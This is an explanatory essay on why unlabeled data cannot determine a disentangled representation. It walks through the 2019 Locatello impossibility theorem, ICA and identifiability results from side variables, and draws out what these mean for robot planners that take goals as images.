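# Why data alone cannot fix a disentangled representation, and what that means for goals given as images

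## What an encoder does, and what a neutral one would be

An encoder is a function that turns an image into a list of numbers. Today it is usually a neural network, a formula with millions or billions of adjustable constants that a training program tunes on many example images. Engineers use encoders because raw images are awkward to compute with. A colour image 256 pixels on a side holds 196,608 values, none of which corresponds by itself to anything a person would name, such as the position of a cup. Engineers hope that such things are easier to work out from the encoder's list. Some robots now use these lists to plan: an operator supplies a photograph of the result he wants, and the robot's software compares encodings to find movements that lead to it.

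*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that no method can in general recover the separate factors behind a set of images from the images alone, without an added assumption or some supervision. A much broader claim is that every encoder has a built-in choice about what matters, and that a goal given as an image is therefore never value-free. Whether this follows from the result depends on what exactly an encoder determines.

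### A cube, a lamp and a camera

A fixed camera points at a table, where a cube slides along a straight groove 100 centimetres long. A lamp with a dimmer hangs above. Nothing else in the scene changes, so two numbers determine each photograph: the cube's position $p$, in centimetres from the left end of the groove, and the lamp's brightness $b$, in percent of its maximum. A way in which scenes can differ is called a *factor of variation*, and this scene has two. Ordinary photographs have many more, and they are less clearly defined. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) gives pose, content, the location of objects and lighting conditions as examples.

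The camera records only pixels, so $p$ and $b$ are *latent variables*, or latents, which are unobserved quantities that help generate an image. The process that turns the latents into an image $x$ is the *mixing function* $g$, so $x = g(p, b)$. Here, the mixing function is the behaviour of light between the lamp and the lens. The name fits because turning up the lamp brightens both the cube and the table, and sliding the cube also moves its shadow across the table. The survey *Representation Learning* (2012) uses shadows to explain why the factors are hard to separate, since shadows overlap and create what looks like an object's edge where there is no object.

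An encoder runs the other way, from $x$ to a list $z$ of *learned latents*, which are its estimates of the quantities behind the picture. The common intuition is that the list is *disentangled* if changing one true factor changes only one learned coordinate, as when one output moves with the cube, another with the dimmer, and neither with both. Locatello and colleagues remark that no formal version of this intuition is generally accepted. One prominent attempt, *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018), defines a representation as disentangled *with respect to* a particular way of splitting up the changes that the world allows, such as into "slide the cube" and "turn the dimmer". Somebody has to supply that split before the definition can be applied.

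Whether training could find those coordinates is a question of *identifiability*. Something is identifiable if the distribution of the data, together with the stated assumptions, determines it. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain the idea with coins. The share of heads over enough flips of a real coin gives its bias, so the bias is identifiable. A computer could instead simulate the coin by drawing a number from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and printing "heads" if the number is above zero. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69 percent of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. More flips would give a more precise estimate of that percentage, but they could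 not show which pair of values produced it.

Theorists rarely require the data to determine the latents completely. They usually ask whether the data fix the latents up to some allowable ambiguity, such as their order, as *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) puts it in a summary that still treats the 2019 result as standing. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether an object's horizontal coordinate should run from left to right or from right to left. Nothing could settle that, and for most purposes the choice doesn't matter. Scale is another tolerated ambiguity. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the standard methods recover independent components only up to an arbitrary scaling, which people do not usually consider a problem. The scaling doesn't matter to someone who wants to read off where the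 cube is, but it may be a serious problem for a machine that adds up differences between two scenes.

Nelson and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A model is *statistically* identifiable if every training run ends in the same representation, up to some simple transformation, and *structurally* identifiable if that representation matches the true factors. If ten runs all returned the sum and the difference of $p$ and $b$, their representations would match one another perfectly, but none would represent the cube and the lamp separately.

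When several solutions fit the data, something else has to pick among them, and this is called an *inductive bias*. Gordon and desJardins, in their survey of the subject, quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. For example, a training rule that favours slowly changing coordinates is an inductive bias. Given video of the table, it would favour a coordinate that tracks a slowly moving cube over one that tracks a flickering lamp.

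The last term is *nuisance*, a factor that is irrelevant to a given purpose. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a nuisance as something that affects the image but carries no information about the task. An encoder has *invariance* to a nuisance if its output carries no information about that nuisance. Under this definition, whether a factor is a nuisance depends on the task. The lamp is a nuisance when a person wants the cube in a certain place, and the cube is a nuisance when they want light to read by. *Visual Representations* (Soatto and Chiuso, 2014) makes the same point about the camera's viewpoint, which is irrelevant to recognising an object but essential to walking around it.

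### A photograph as a goal

A robot arm is at the table, within reach of both the cube and the dimmer. The operator sets the cube on a painted mark at 40 centimetres, takes a photograph, and later gives the arm that photograph as its goal.

The robot system in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) shows how software can act on such an instruction. Its encoder turns each frame into a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 1,408 numbers in each. That makes 360,448 numbers, more than the frame itself contains, so an encoder need not make images smaller. A second network, the predictor, takes the current frame's encoding and a proposed movement, and estimates the next frame's encoding. The developers trained the predictor on just under 62 hours of video from a tabletop arm, without labels for which task the arm was attempting or whether it succeeded.

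To plan, the software first encodes the goal photograph. It then draws a batch of random movement sequences, runs the predictor on each, and measures how far the predicted final encoding is from the goal's encoding. It keeps the best few sequences, draws a new batch resembling them, and repeats this for several rounds. This search is called the cross-entropy method. The arm carries out only the first movement of the best sequence, then the camera takes a new frame and the search starts again. On real arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, this procedure brought the gripper to within 4 centimetres of its target in all three reaching tests.

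The method has since grown. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, and their largest models grasp, lift and place objects on a real arm from a single goal image. The principle has stayed the same. The number that steers the search is the *goal distance*,

$$d = \lVert \hat z - z_g \rVert,$$

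where $\hat z$ is the predicted encoding of a state and $z_g$ the encoding of the goal photograph. In a planner of this kind, as *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out, nothing but this distance decides how the candidates rank. The operator's intention enters only through $z_g$.

When the operator took his photograph, the lamp was at 70 percent, and he gave it no thought. The photograph specifies the lamp's brightness just as firmly as the cube's position, and nothing in it shows which he cared about. Suppose someone has since dimmed the lamp to 20 percent. The photograph doesn't determine whether the arm should push the cube, turn the dimmer, or do both, or which it should do first if time is short. The encoder and the distance measure together determine this, whether or not anyone thought about it.

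### Axes, discarding and weighting

Choosing an encoder for this arm settles three separate matters, and much confusion comes from running them together.

One is the *axes* along which the encoding describes the scene. An encoder might output $(p, b)$. Another might output $(p + b,\; p - b)$, so that a cube at 40 under a lamp at 70 becomes $(110, -30)$. The mixed pair is entangled, because sliding the cube by a centimetre changes both numbers. It is also complete, because half the sum of the two outputs gives the position and half their difference gives the brightness. The 2019 theorem is directly about only the choice of axes. Locatello and colleagues scramble the factors with a bijection, a map that sends different scenes to different codes and can always be undone, so no information is lost.

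An encoder can also *discard* information. One that outputs $p$ alone is perfectly invariant to the lamp, so a planner using it would push the cube to the mark and leave the room dark. If the encoder outputs only $b$, the arm would turn the dimmer to 70 and stop, with the goal distance at zero and the cube where it was. *Representation Learning* distinguishes disentangling, which keeps information, from invariance, which drops it. Choosing axes and choosing what to discard are separate decisions. Achille and Soatto observe that even an encoder that keeps everything the task needs, keeps as little else as possible and ignores every nuisance would not be unique, because any bijection of its output has the same properties. Complete agreement on what to discard would therefore still leave the axes undetermined.

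*Weighting* is the easiest of the three to overlook. If the encoder that outputs $(p, b)$ gives the position in millimetres instead of centimetres, the axes are the same and nothing is missing, but in a distance that adds up absolute differences, the cube now counts for ten times as much relative to the lamp. The weights depend on both the encoder and the distance, and designers make different choices for each. *V-JEPA 2* and *RoboJEPA* add up absolute differences. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses squared differences, and *Efficient Image-Goal Navigation with Representative Latent World Model* (2025) uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two encodings and ignores their lengths. Training recipes can also set the weights. *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains its encoder to push the encodings towards a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. If two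 of those directions happened to be position and brightness, a typical change of the lamp in the training images would count for as much as a typical change of the cube, regardless of how much anyone cared about each.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) show how much the comparison alone can matter in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*. They did not change the encoder or the predictor, and trained only a small network that transforms the encodings just before the planner compares them. In a simulated task where a ball must pass through a doorway to reach its goal, successes rose from 27 to 49 out of 50. The network can bend the space of encodings as well as stretch it, so the experiment does not test the effect of weights alone. It does establish that an encoder, even with an accurate predictor, does not determine how to score a state against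 a goal.

The 2019 theorem covers only the axes, so any claim that encoders must discard something, or must weight what they keep in some way, needs a separate argument.

### What "neutral" could mean

An encoder that throws nothing away is neutral about what to discard, but not about how much weight each change gets. Soatto and Chiuso come close to endorsing such an encoder for the case where nobody knows the task. They argue that the only optimal representation is then the trivial one that stores all the data, since the task might turn out to be a question about a single pixel. The unequal weights appear when the arm compares raw photographs. If the cube fills 2 percent of the frame, moving it alters about 4 percent of the pixels, shadows aside, whereas dimming the lamp alters nearly all of them. In most such scenes, a planner that minimised pixel differences would adjust the dimmer before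 moving the cube.

Roboticists tend to want a neutral encoder instead. Zhou and colleagues argue that the encoder in a general-purpose planner should be independent of task and environment, and they use one already trained on a broad collection of images without a particular robot task in mind. It is neutral in the sense that nobody fitted it to a task. That is useful, but the encoder can still represent some features more strongly than others, and miss some entirely, in ways nobody chose. *Representation Learning* gives a similar rule: disentangle as many factors as possible, discard as little as is practical and, if something has to go, drop the directions of variation that are rarest in the training data. The rule mentions no purpose, but what it drops still depends on how the data was collected. If the people who photographed the table nearly always had the lamp on full, changes in the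 lamp's brightness are what the rule would drop.

Under a stricter standard, an encoder would be neutral only if the images alone determined it, with no influence from anyone's assumptions or habits. The claim that no such encoder exists has a weaker and a stronger version.

The weak form of the claim is that the data do not determine the encoder. Two encoders can fit the same images equally well and still differ in their axes, in what they discard, or in how they weight what they keep. Choosing between them then requires something other than the images. Mathematics and experiments can test this claim.

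The strong form of the claim is that choosing an encoder is a value judgement. Whoever chooses the encoder, or the procedure that produces it, also decides what matters in a scene and what an agent may ignore, and that decision applies to every goal photograph passed through the encoder.

One can accept the weak form and reject the strong one, because an added assumption may just be a guess about facts. "The cube and the lamp change independently of each other" is true or false of this table, and a person could check it. "Ten centimetres of cube matter as much as half the lamp's range" is not true or false of the table, though it might be true or false of the operator, who presumably has some view of how much a dark room would bother him. A defender of the strong form has to show that every encoder contains at least one element like the second statement, and that in choosing it a designer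 does more than guess at facts about the scene or about what the operator wants.

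## The proof that data alone do not determine the factors

There is a proof of the weak form of the claim for the choice of axes. The proof grew out of an older signal-processing problem, where the data do determine the factors under the right conditions. The reason that problem has a solution also explains why the general problem has none.

### Unmixing weighted sums

Two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the weights depend on who stands closer. *Independent component analysis*, or ICA, is a family of methods for recovering the voices when nobody knows the weights. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in *Independent Component Analysis*, the standard textbook, trace it to the early 1980s. The model is

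$$x = As,$$

where $s$ lists the sources (here the two voices), $A$ is a square matrix of unknown weights, and $x$ lists the recordings. In the vocabulary of encoders, the sources are latents, and the mixing function can only multiply and add.

ICA assumes that the sources are *independent*, which means that knowing one of them is no help in guessing another. In the textbook's first example, each of two sources is equally likely to take any value in a fixed range, so a scatter plot of one against the other fills a square. The mixing matrix

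$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 10 \\ 10 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

stretches that square into a parallelogram. The recordings are no longer independent, because when one of them is at its maximum the other can have only one value. The sides of the parallelogram run in the directions of the two columns of $A$. Someone who had never seen the matrix could read those directions off the plot.

Most distributions have no sharp edges to look for, so practical methods usually begin with whitening, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a variance of one. Whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, but a tilted one. It cannot correct the tilt, because white data stay white after any rotation. For $n$ sources, whitening reduces the number of unknowns in the mixing matrix from $n^2$ to $n(n-1)/2$, which is a single angle when there are two sources.

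Requiring the coordinates to be independent determines the angle. In a tilted square, a point at the far right corner can have only one height, so the horizontal coordinate carries information about the vertical one. The coordinates are independent only when the square's sides line up with the axes.

This fails if both sources follow the bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. After whitening, their joint density is proportional to

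$$e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the centre. The scatter plot is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so no amount of recording would reveal the tilt.

For other distributions, the search for the angle relies on the fact that a sum of independent quantities is usually closer to a bell curve than its parts are. One measure of the difference from a bell curve is *excess kurtosis*. For a quantity with mean zero and variance one, it is the average fourth power minus 3, which comes to 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, works out how it behaves in a mixture. If the weights satisfy $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1$, the mixture $w_1s_1 + w_2s_2$ has excess kurtosis

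$$w_1^4 k_1 + w_2^4 k_2,$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ belong to the sources. An equal mixture of two uniform sources has $w_1^4 = w_2^4 = 1/4$, which gives −0.6. The value returns to −1.2 only when one of the weights is zero, and at that angle the method has isolated a source. With two Gaussian sources the result is zero at every angle.

Kurtosis is only a convenient tool here. Forré gives an example of a non-Gaussian quantity with zero excess kurtosis: it equals 0 two-thirds of the time, and otherwise $a$ or $-a$ with equal probability. ICA can still recover such sources in principle. The reason is the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) states as background. If two weighted sums of the same independent sources are independent of each other, every source that appears in both must be Gaussian. Two recordings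 that share a non-Gaussian source are therefore dependent, and enough data will reveal the dependence. It follows that if at most one source is Gaussian, the recordings determine all the sources up to order, sign and scale. A single Gaussian source can still be recovered because there is no second Gaussian source for it to mix with.

### Darmois's construction

The pixels in a photograph of the table depend nonlinearly on the cube's position and the lamp's brightness. Sliding the cube doesn't add a fixed pattern to the image, and the same slide changes the pixels more under a bright lamp than under a dim one. A more general method allows any smooth, invertible mixing function and looks for any transformation of the data whose outputs are independent. Independent outputs are the sources when the mixing is linear, but they need not be when it is nonlinear, as Georges Darmois's work in the early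 1950s already implied.

A growth chart illustrates the construction. Older children are taller, so age and height are strongly dependent. But a child's height percentile among children of the same age is independent of age, because the percentiles in every age group are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Any two dependent quantities can be turned into an independent pair in this way.

Suppose two instruments at the table give readings $x_1$ and $x_2$, which together determine the position and the brightness. Darmois's method has two steps:

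1. Replace $x_1$ by its rank among all readings of the first instrument. The rank is the share of readings that are no larger, a number between 0 and 1. Call it $z_1$.
2. Replace $x_2$ by its rank among only those scenes that have the same $x_1$. Call it $z_2$.

Whatever $x_1$ is, the ranks within its group spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $z_1$ says nothing about $z_2$. With more readings, one ranks the third among the scenes that share the first two, and so on. In general,

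$$z_i = P(X_i \le x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

An example shows that these independent outputs are not the factors. Suppose the cube's position $p$ and the lamp's brightness $b$ are measured as fractions of their ranges, every combination is equally likely, and the instruments read $x_1 = p + b$ and $x_2 = p - b$. With the cube at 0.84 and the lamp at 0.50, the first reading is 1.34, which is at least as high as 78 percent of all possible sums, so $z_1 = 0.78$. Among scenes whose sum is 1.34, the cube is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.34 to 1. The second reading rises with $p$, so its rank among these scenes is $(0.84 - 0.34)/0.66$, and $z_2 = 0.76$. The coordinates $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and uniform, yet each depends on both the cube and the lamp. Linear ICA would have unmixed these readings correctly because it considers only weighted sums, but a method that may also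 use nonlinear transformations can return $z_1$ and $z_2$ instead.

There are many such false solutions. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that putting $x_2$ first gives a different one. Hyvärinen and colleagues, in their 2023 review of identifiability theory, add that one can treat the first output of almost any transformation of the readings as an independent component. Knowing how the true sources are distributed doesn't help, because one can stretch each false component until its distribution matches. The first measured variable would always count as an independent component, a consequence that Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) call absurd in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*. For a camera, that variable could be the brightness of the top-left pixel.

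Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalized this in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998). They showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing functions are unrestricted, and explained how to construct families of them. Their full paper followed in 1999.

Counting equations and unknowns shows why data alone do not determine the factors. Lin made an argument of this kind, which Hyvärinen and colleagues describe in their textbook. If two sources are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of one plus a function of the other, so its mixed second derivative is zero. This gives one equation at each point of the scatter plot. In the linear case, the unknowns are the directions of the two columns of $A$, which are the same everywhere, so two points can provide enough equations. But if the sources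 are Gaussian, the second derivatives are also the same everywhere, and a second point gives the same equation as the first. A nonlinear mixing function is roughly linear near any one point, but with a different matrix at each point, so each new point adds unknowns as well as an equation.

### The 2019 theorem

Locatello and colleagues start from the factors and not from the readings. Let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ be at least two independent factors, so that $d > 1$ and the density is a product, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. The *support* of $z$ is the set of values that can occur. Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues is that there are infinitely many bijections $f$ from the support to itself that satisfy both

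$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j,$$

and

$$P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u) \quad \text{for all } u \text{ in the support}.$$

The first condition means that a small change in any one true factor changes every new coordinate, except perhaps at a negligible set of points. Locatello and colleagues then call $z$ and $f(z)$ completely entangled. The second condition means that the new coordinates have the same distribution as the old ones.

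The proof builds such an $f$ by transforming the factors into a round cloud, rotating the cloud, and then reversing the first transformation. It uses a round cloud because rotation leaves one unchanged, whereas it would change a square. An example is the scene with the cube at 84 centimetres and the lamp at 50 percent, again with every combination equally likely.

1. **Replace each factor by its rank.** If $F_i$ is the cumulative distribution of factor $i$, compute $F_i(z_i)$. The ranks here are $(0.84, 0.50)$. They are uniform, and they are independent because each calculation involves only one factor.
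2. **Replace each rank by the Gaussian value that has the same rank.** This uses $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard bell curve's cumulative distribution $\Phi$. A value of 1 is above about 84 percent of a standard bell curve and a value of 0 is above half of it, so the pair becomes about $(1, 0)$.
3. **Rotate by a matrix $R$ with no zero entry.** A 45-degree rotation has entries of 0.71 and −0.71, and takes $(1, 0)$ to $(0.71, 0.71)$.
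4. **Undo the first two steps.** A value of 0.71 is above about 76 percent of a bell curve, so the ranks are $(0.76, 0.76)$. Read as a position and a brightness, they are 76 centimetres and 76 percent.

In one line,

$$f(z) = F^{-1}\big(\Phi(R\,\Phi^{-1}(F(z)))\big),$$

where $F$, $\Phi$ and their inverses act on each coordinate separately. The published proof uses a reflection, $R = I - 2vv^{T}$ for a suitable unit vector $v$, which has the advantage of working for any number of factors. (Its off-diagonal entries are $-2v_iv_j$. The appendix has $-v_iv_j$, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) Any orthogonal matrix without zeros will do. With two factors, every rotation angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees gives another $f$, which is why the family is infinite.

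The scrambling leaves the distribution unchanged because it mixes the factors only by rotating a round Gaussian cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. For example, a quarter of all scenes originally have the cube left of the middle and the lamp below half, and after the scrambling a quarter have both new coordinates below 0.50. In the Gaussian plane, the second group fills a quarter-plane turned through 45 degrees, and every quarter-plane with its corner at the centre contains a quarter of the cloud's points. Rotating the original square directly would change the distribution. A 45-degree turn about its middle would give the scene with both factors at their maximum a lamp setting of 121 percent, and such impossible values would reveal the rotation.

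Two more scenes show the entanglement.

| Cube and lamp | Gaussian values | After rotation | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 cm, 50% | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.76, 0.76) |
| 50 cm, 50% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 84 cm, 84% | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0.50, 0.92) |

Between the first and second rows only the cube moves, and both new coordinates change. Between the first and third rows only the lamp changes, and again both coordinates change. To show that this happens almost everywhere, write $a_i(z_i) = \Phi^{-1}(F_i(z_i))$ for the first two steps together. The chain rule gives

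$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} = R_{ij}\,\frac{a_j'(z_j)}{a_i'(f_i(z))}.$$

Both slopes are positive wherever the factors have positive density, and $R_{ij}$ is never zero, so the derivative is never zero there.

### Two models with the same photographs

The theorem is about factors, and a learning program sees only images. To get from one to the other, compare two accounts of where the photographs come from. In the first, chance picks a position $p$ and a brightness $b$ independently, and the camera records $x = g(p, b)$. In the second, chance picks two numbers $u$ and $v$ independently from the same distributions. The inverse of the scrambling map turns them into a position and a brightness, and the camera records

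$$x = g(f^{-1}(u, v)).$$

For the photograph of the cube at 84 centimetres with the lamp at 50 percent, the factors are $(84, 50)$ in the first account and $(76, 76)$ in the second.

Every photograph has the same probability under both accounts. An encoder that outputs $(p, b)$ is disentangled under the first account and entangled under the second. The reverse holds for an encoder that outputs $(u, v)$. A training program that receives only photographs gets the same input whichever account is true, so it cannot adapt its encoder to the true one. Any encoder it produces is therefore entangled under at least one of the accounts.

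The argument applies to any program, however it works and however large its network is. As with the simulated coin, more data would not help either. In their 2020 commentary, Locatello and colleagues contrast this with learning from labelled examples, where even the simple method of copying the labels of the most similar known images gets the right answer with enough data.

The images alone cannot rule out the second account, even though each of its factors moves the cube and changes the lamp at the same time. Someone in the room could learn that the cube and the lamp are separate by pushing the cube and seeing that the lamp stays the same, but that is an experiment, and a set of unordered photographs does not contain its result. A more careful objection to the second account is that $g(f^{-1}(u,v))$ is a more complicated function than $g(p,b)$, and that a learner should prefer the simpler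 one. That may well be good advice, but the preference is an inductive bias because it comes from the learner and not from the images.

The argument is even simpler for the methods in common use in 2019. Most were versions of the *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short list of latents and rebuild the image from it. The usual form assumes that the latents are independent Gaussians with equal variance. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the old result about Gaussian sources then applies directly. Because the latents already form a round cloud, the third step of the proof alone produces a rival solution.

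### What the theorem leaves open

Locatello and colleagues write that the theorem may not surprise readers who know the literature on causality or ICA, where it was already clear that infinitely many models can produce the same distribution of observations. They claim novelty for the explicit construction of two sets of latents that are completely entangled with each other, but the method has precedents. According to *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022), the 1999 paper gave two general recipes for false solutions, Darmois's and one based on transformations that preserve the distribution of the sources. The scrambling map $f$ is one of these transformations.

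The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and have a density. It does not cover a lamp with an on-off switch instead of a dimmer, or a table where somebody tends to turn up the lamp when the cube is at the far end. In a footnote, Locatello and colleagues say they expect a similar result for dependent factors, and they repeat this in the journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020). Darmois's construction makes this plausible, because ranking within groups turns dependent factors into independent uniform ones, which one can then make Gaussian and rotate as before.

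"Completely entangled" only requires every derivative to be non-zero, however small. A rotation of one degree satisfies the definition, although the resulting coordinates would follow the cube and the lamp so closely that few users would notice the difference. The theorem matters because the same family also contains the 45-degree rotation, and the images provide no evidence for choosing between the two.

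The scrambling map is invertible, so a second network trained on photographs labelled with the true values could learn to recover $(84, 50)$ from $(76, 76)$. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that an encoder trained without labels fails to encode the cube. A planner that reduced the goal distance to zero in the scrambled coordinates would still put both the cube and the lamp where the photograph shows them.

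The theorem rules out a method of disentangling without labels that works for every possible way of generating images. The most common misreading is that disentangling without labels must fail. The theorem guarantees that a rival solution exists, but not that training will reach it. In their commentary, Locatello and colleagues say that some models may naturally settle on the true factors, because real scenes have structure that the theorem does not account for. They had followed their proof with an experiment on more than 12,000 trained models to see what happens in practice.

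An older experiment in the textbook by Hyvärinen and colleagues shows that the original signals can be recovered approximately. The experimenters used a randomly chosen neural network to mix eight artificial signals nonlinearly into 20 outputs, and added noise. Linear ICA did badly, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.7 decibels, so the recovered signal was only about 1.2 times as strong as the error. A nonlinear method that favours models no more complex than the data require reached 17.3 decibels, or about 54 times the error. Infinitely many false solutions with independent components existed in this case too, but the method came close to the true one, presumably because the mixing network resembled the networks it was built to fit.

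Locatello and colleagues conclude that inductive biases are necessary on both the models and the data. A bias in the model makes training settle on a particular set of solutions, which will be wrong unless the data have the matching structure. Linear ICA has a strong model bias because it considers only weighted sums. It works on microphone recordings, where sounds add together, but it failed on the eight signals, where the mixing was nonlinear. In a video where the cube shook and the lamp slowly dimmed, a rule that favours slowly changing coordinates would pick out the lamp and not the cube.

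The images alone may not show whether the data match the bias. With the eight signals, the experimenters could compare the output with the signals they had started from. They also ran their method on readings from 30 sensors in a pulp mill and extracted ten underlying signals, which reproduced the readings very accurately. They thought these signals might have a physical meaning, but they had no true signals to compare them with, and they wrote that confirming the interpretation would take further study.

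## Theorems that recover the factors from extra information about the data

A *side variable* is an observed quantity $u$ that comes with an image and is related to the factors behind it, such as the time a photograph was taken, a class label, or the previous frame of a video. Knowing it may be enough to rule out the scrambled coordinates. The rotation in the 2019 proof cannot be detected because it turns a round cloud of points, which looks the same afterward. A side variable lets a learner divide the cloud into parts that need not be round, so a rotation may be detectable.

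### Three sessions at the table

Suppose the photographs come from three sessions, and each file name shows which session its photograph came from. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the cube's position and the lamp's brightness, measured from the middle of their ranges and scaled so that each follows a standard normal distribution in the first session. (This ignores the limits of the groove and the dimmer.) Compared with the first session, the operator varies the cube's position twice as widely in the second and the lamp's brightness twice as widely in the third. Within each session, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent.

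| Session | Spread of cube | Spread of lamp | Correlation of the coordinates after a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.6 |

In the first session the cloud is round and the rotation is invisible. In the second it is an ellipse along the cube's axis, so the rotated coordinates rise and fall together. A model that needs independent coordinates in every session cannot use them. If the operator lost the file names and pooled equal numbers of photographs, the two correlations would cancel.

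The file names also give a direct reading of each factor. Compare how common a photograph $x$ is in the second session with how common it is in the first:

$$\frac{p(x \mid u=2)}{p(x \mid u=1)} = \tfrac12\, e^{3s_1^2/8}.$$

Both probabilities depend on how the camera turns scenes into pixels, but the camera is the same in both sessions, so its effect cancels in their ratio. The ratio therefore depends only on the cube. A photograph with the cube in the middle is half as common in the second session as in the first, and one with the cube two units away is 2.2 times as common, regardless of the lamp. Comparing the third session with the first gives a ratio that depends only on the lamp.

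### The theorem for side variables

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a general result. In their model an image is $x = f(z) + \varepsilon$, where $z$ lists $n$ factors, $\varepsilon$ is noise that does not depend on them, and the mixing function $f$ never sends two different scenes to the same image. Given the side variable, the factors have the density

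$$p(z \mid u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big].$$

Because the density is a product, the factors are independent once $u$ is known. Each factor has $k$ fixed functions $T_{ij}$, its *sufficient statistics*, and the side variable $u$ acts only by changing their coefficients $\lambda_{ij}$. $Q_i$ is also fixed, and $Z_i$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This form is an exponential family. A bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$ has one statistic, $z^2$, with the coefficient $-1/(2\sigma^2)$. If the centre can also move, $z$ is a second statistic.

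The main condition is that the side variable takes at least $nk+1$ distinct values $u_0, \dots, u_{nk}$ for which the matrix

$$L = \big(\lambda(u_1)-\lambda(u_0),\; \dots,\; \lambda(u_{nk})-\lambda(u_0)\big)$$

is invertible. Two factors with one statistic each therefore need three values. At the table, the coefficients are $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, $(-\tfrac18, -\tfrac12)$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac18)$. Subtracting the first pair from the others gives a matrix with 3/8 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which is invertible.

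Under this condition and some technical ones, any two models that give the same distribution of images for every $u$ satisfy

$$T\big(f^{-1}(x)\big) = A\,\tilde T\big(\tilde f^{-1}(x)\big) + c,$$

where the tilde marks the second model, $A$ is an invertible matrix and $c$ is a constant vector. The proof first removes the noise and then takes logarithms of ratios like the one above. Each of the $nk$ comparisons gives an equation that is linear in the statistics, and an invertible $L$ lets one solve them. All that can differ between the models is a linear mixing of the statistics. Two further theorems remove most of that freedom. If each factor has at least two statistics, or has one that both rises and falls, as $z^2$ does, then under mild smoothness conditions each learned latent depends on only one true factor. The order of the latents and a separate transformation of each one remain undetermined.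 At the table, a learner that also assumes bell curves centred on zero would recover $s_1$ and $s_2$ up to order, sign and scale.

More sessions help only if they differ in the right way. Suppose the operator shifts the cube's average position to the right in one session and raises the lamp's average brightness in another, but keeps the spread the same in all three. Each session is then a round cloud with its own centre. Rotating the coordinates still gives three round clouds, so the rotated coordinates fit the data just as well. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that $A$ cannot be reduced to a reordering in this case.

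They tested their method on five artificial signals, divided into 40 time segments of 1,000 samples each and mixed by a neural network. They matched each learned latent with a true signal and averaged the correlations. Their method scored above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants meant to disentangle did not come close to recovering the true signals.

*On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Lyu and Fu, 2022) restates an earlier theorem by Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019) that does not assume an exponential family. Engineers train a network to distinguish real pairs of an image and its side variable from pairs with shuffled side variables. With unlimited data, the best possible network computes $\log p(x\mid u) - \log p(x)$, again a log-ratio of probabilities. For $D$ factors, the theorem requires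 $2D+1$ suitably different values of the side variable, so the table would need five sessions.

### Whether anyone can check the assumptions

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries*, point out that the side variable has to come from labels outside the scene, and that these labels must make all the factors independent of one another. They propose instead using a factor that is easy to observe, such as the joint angle of a robot arm visible in the picture. But changing that factor also changes how the others appear in the image, so the camera's contribution no longer cancels. Kim and colleagues restore the argument by assuming that the mixing function preserves volume and that we already know which factors influence which. Even then, they recover only groups of factors.

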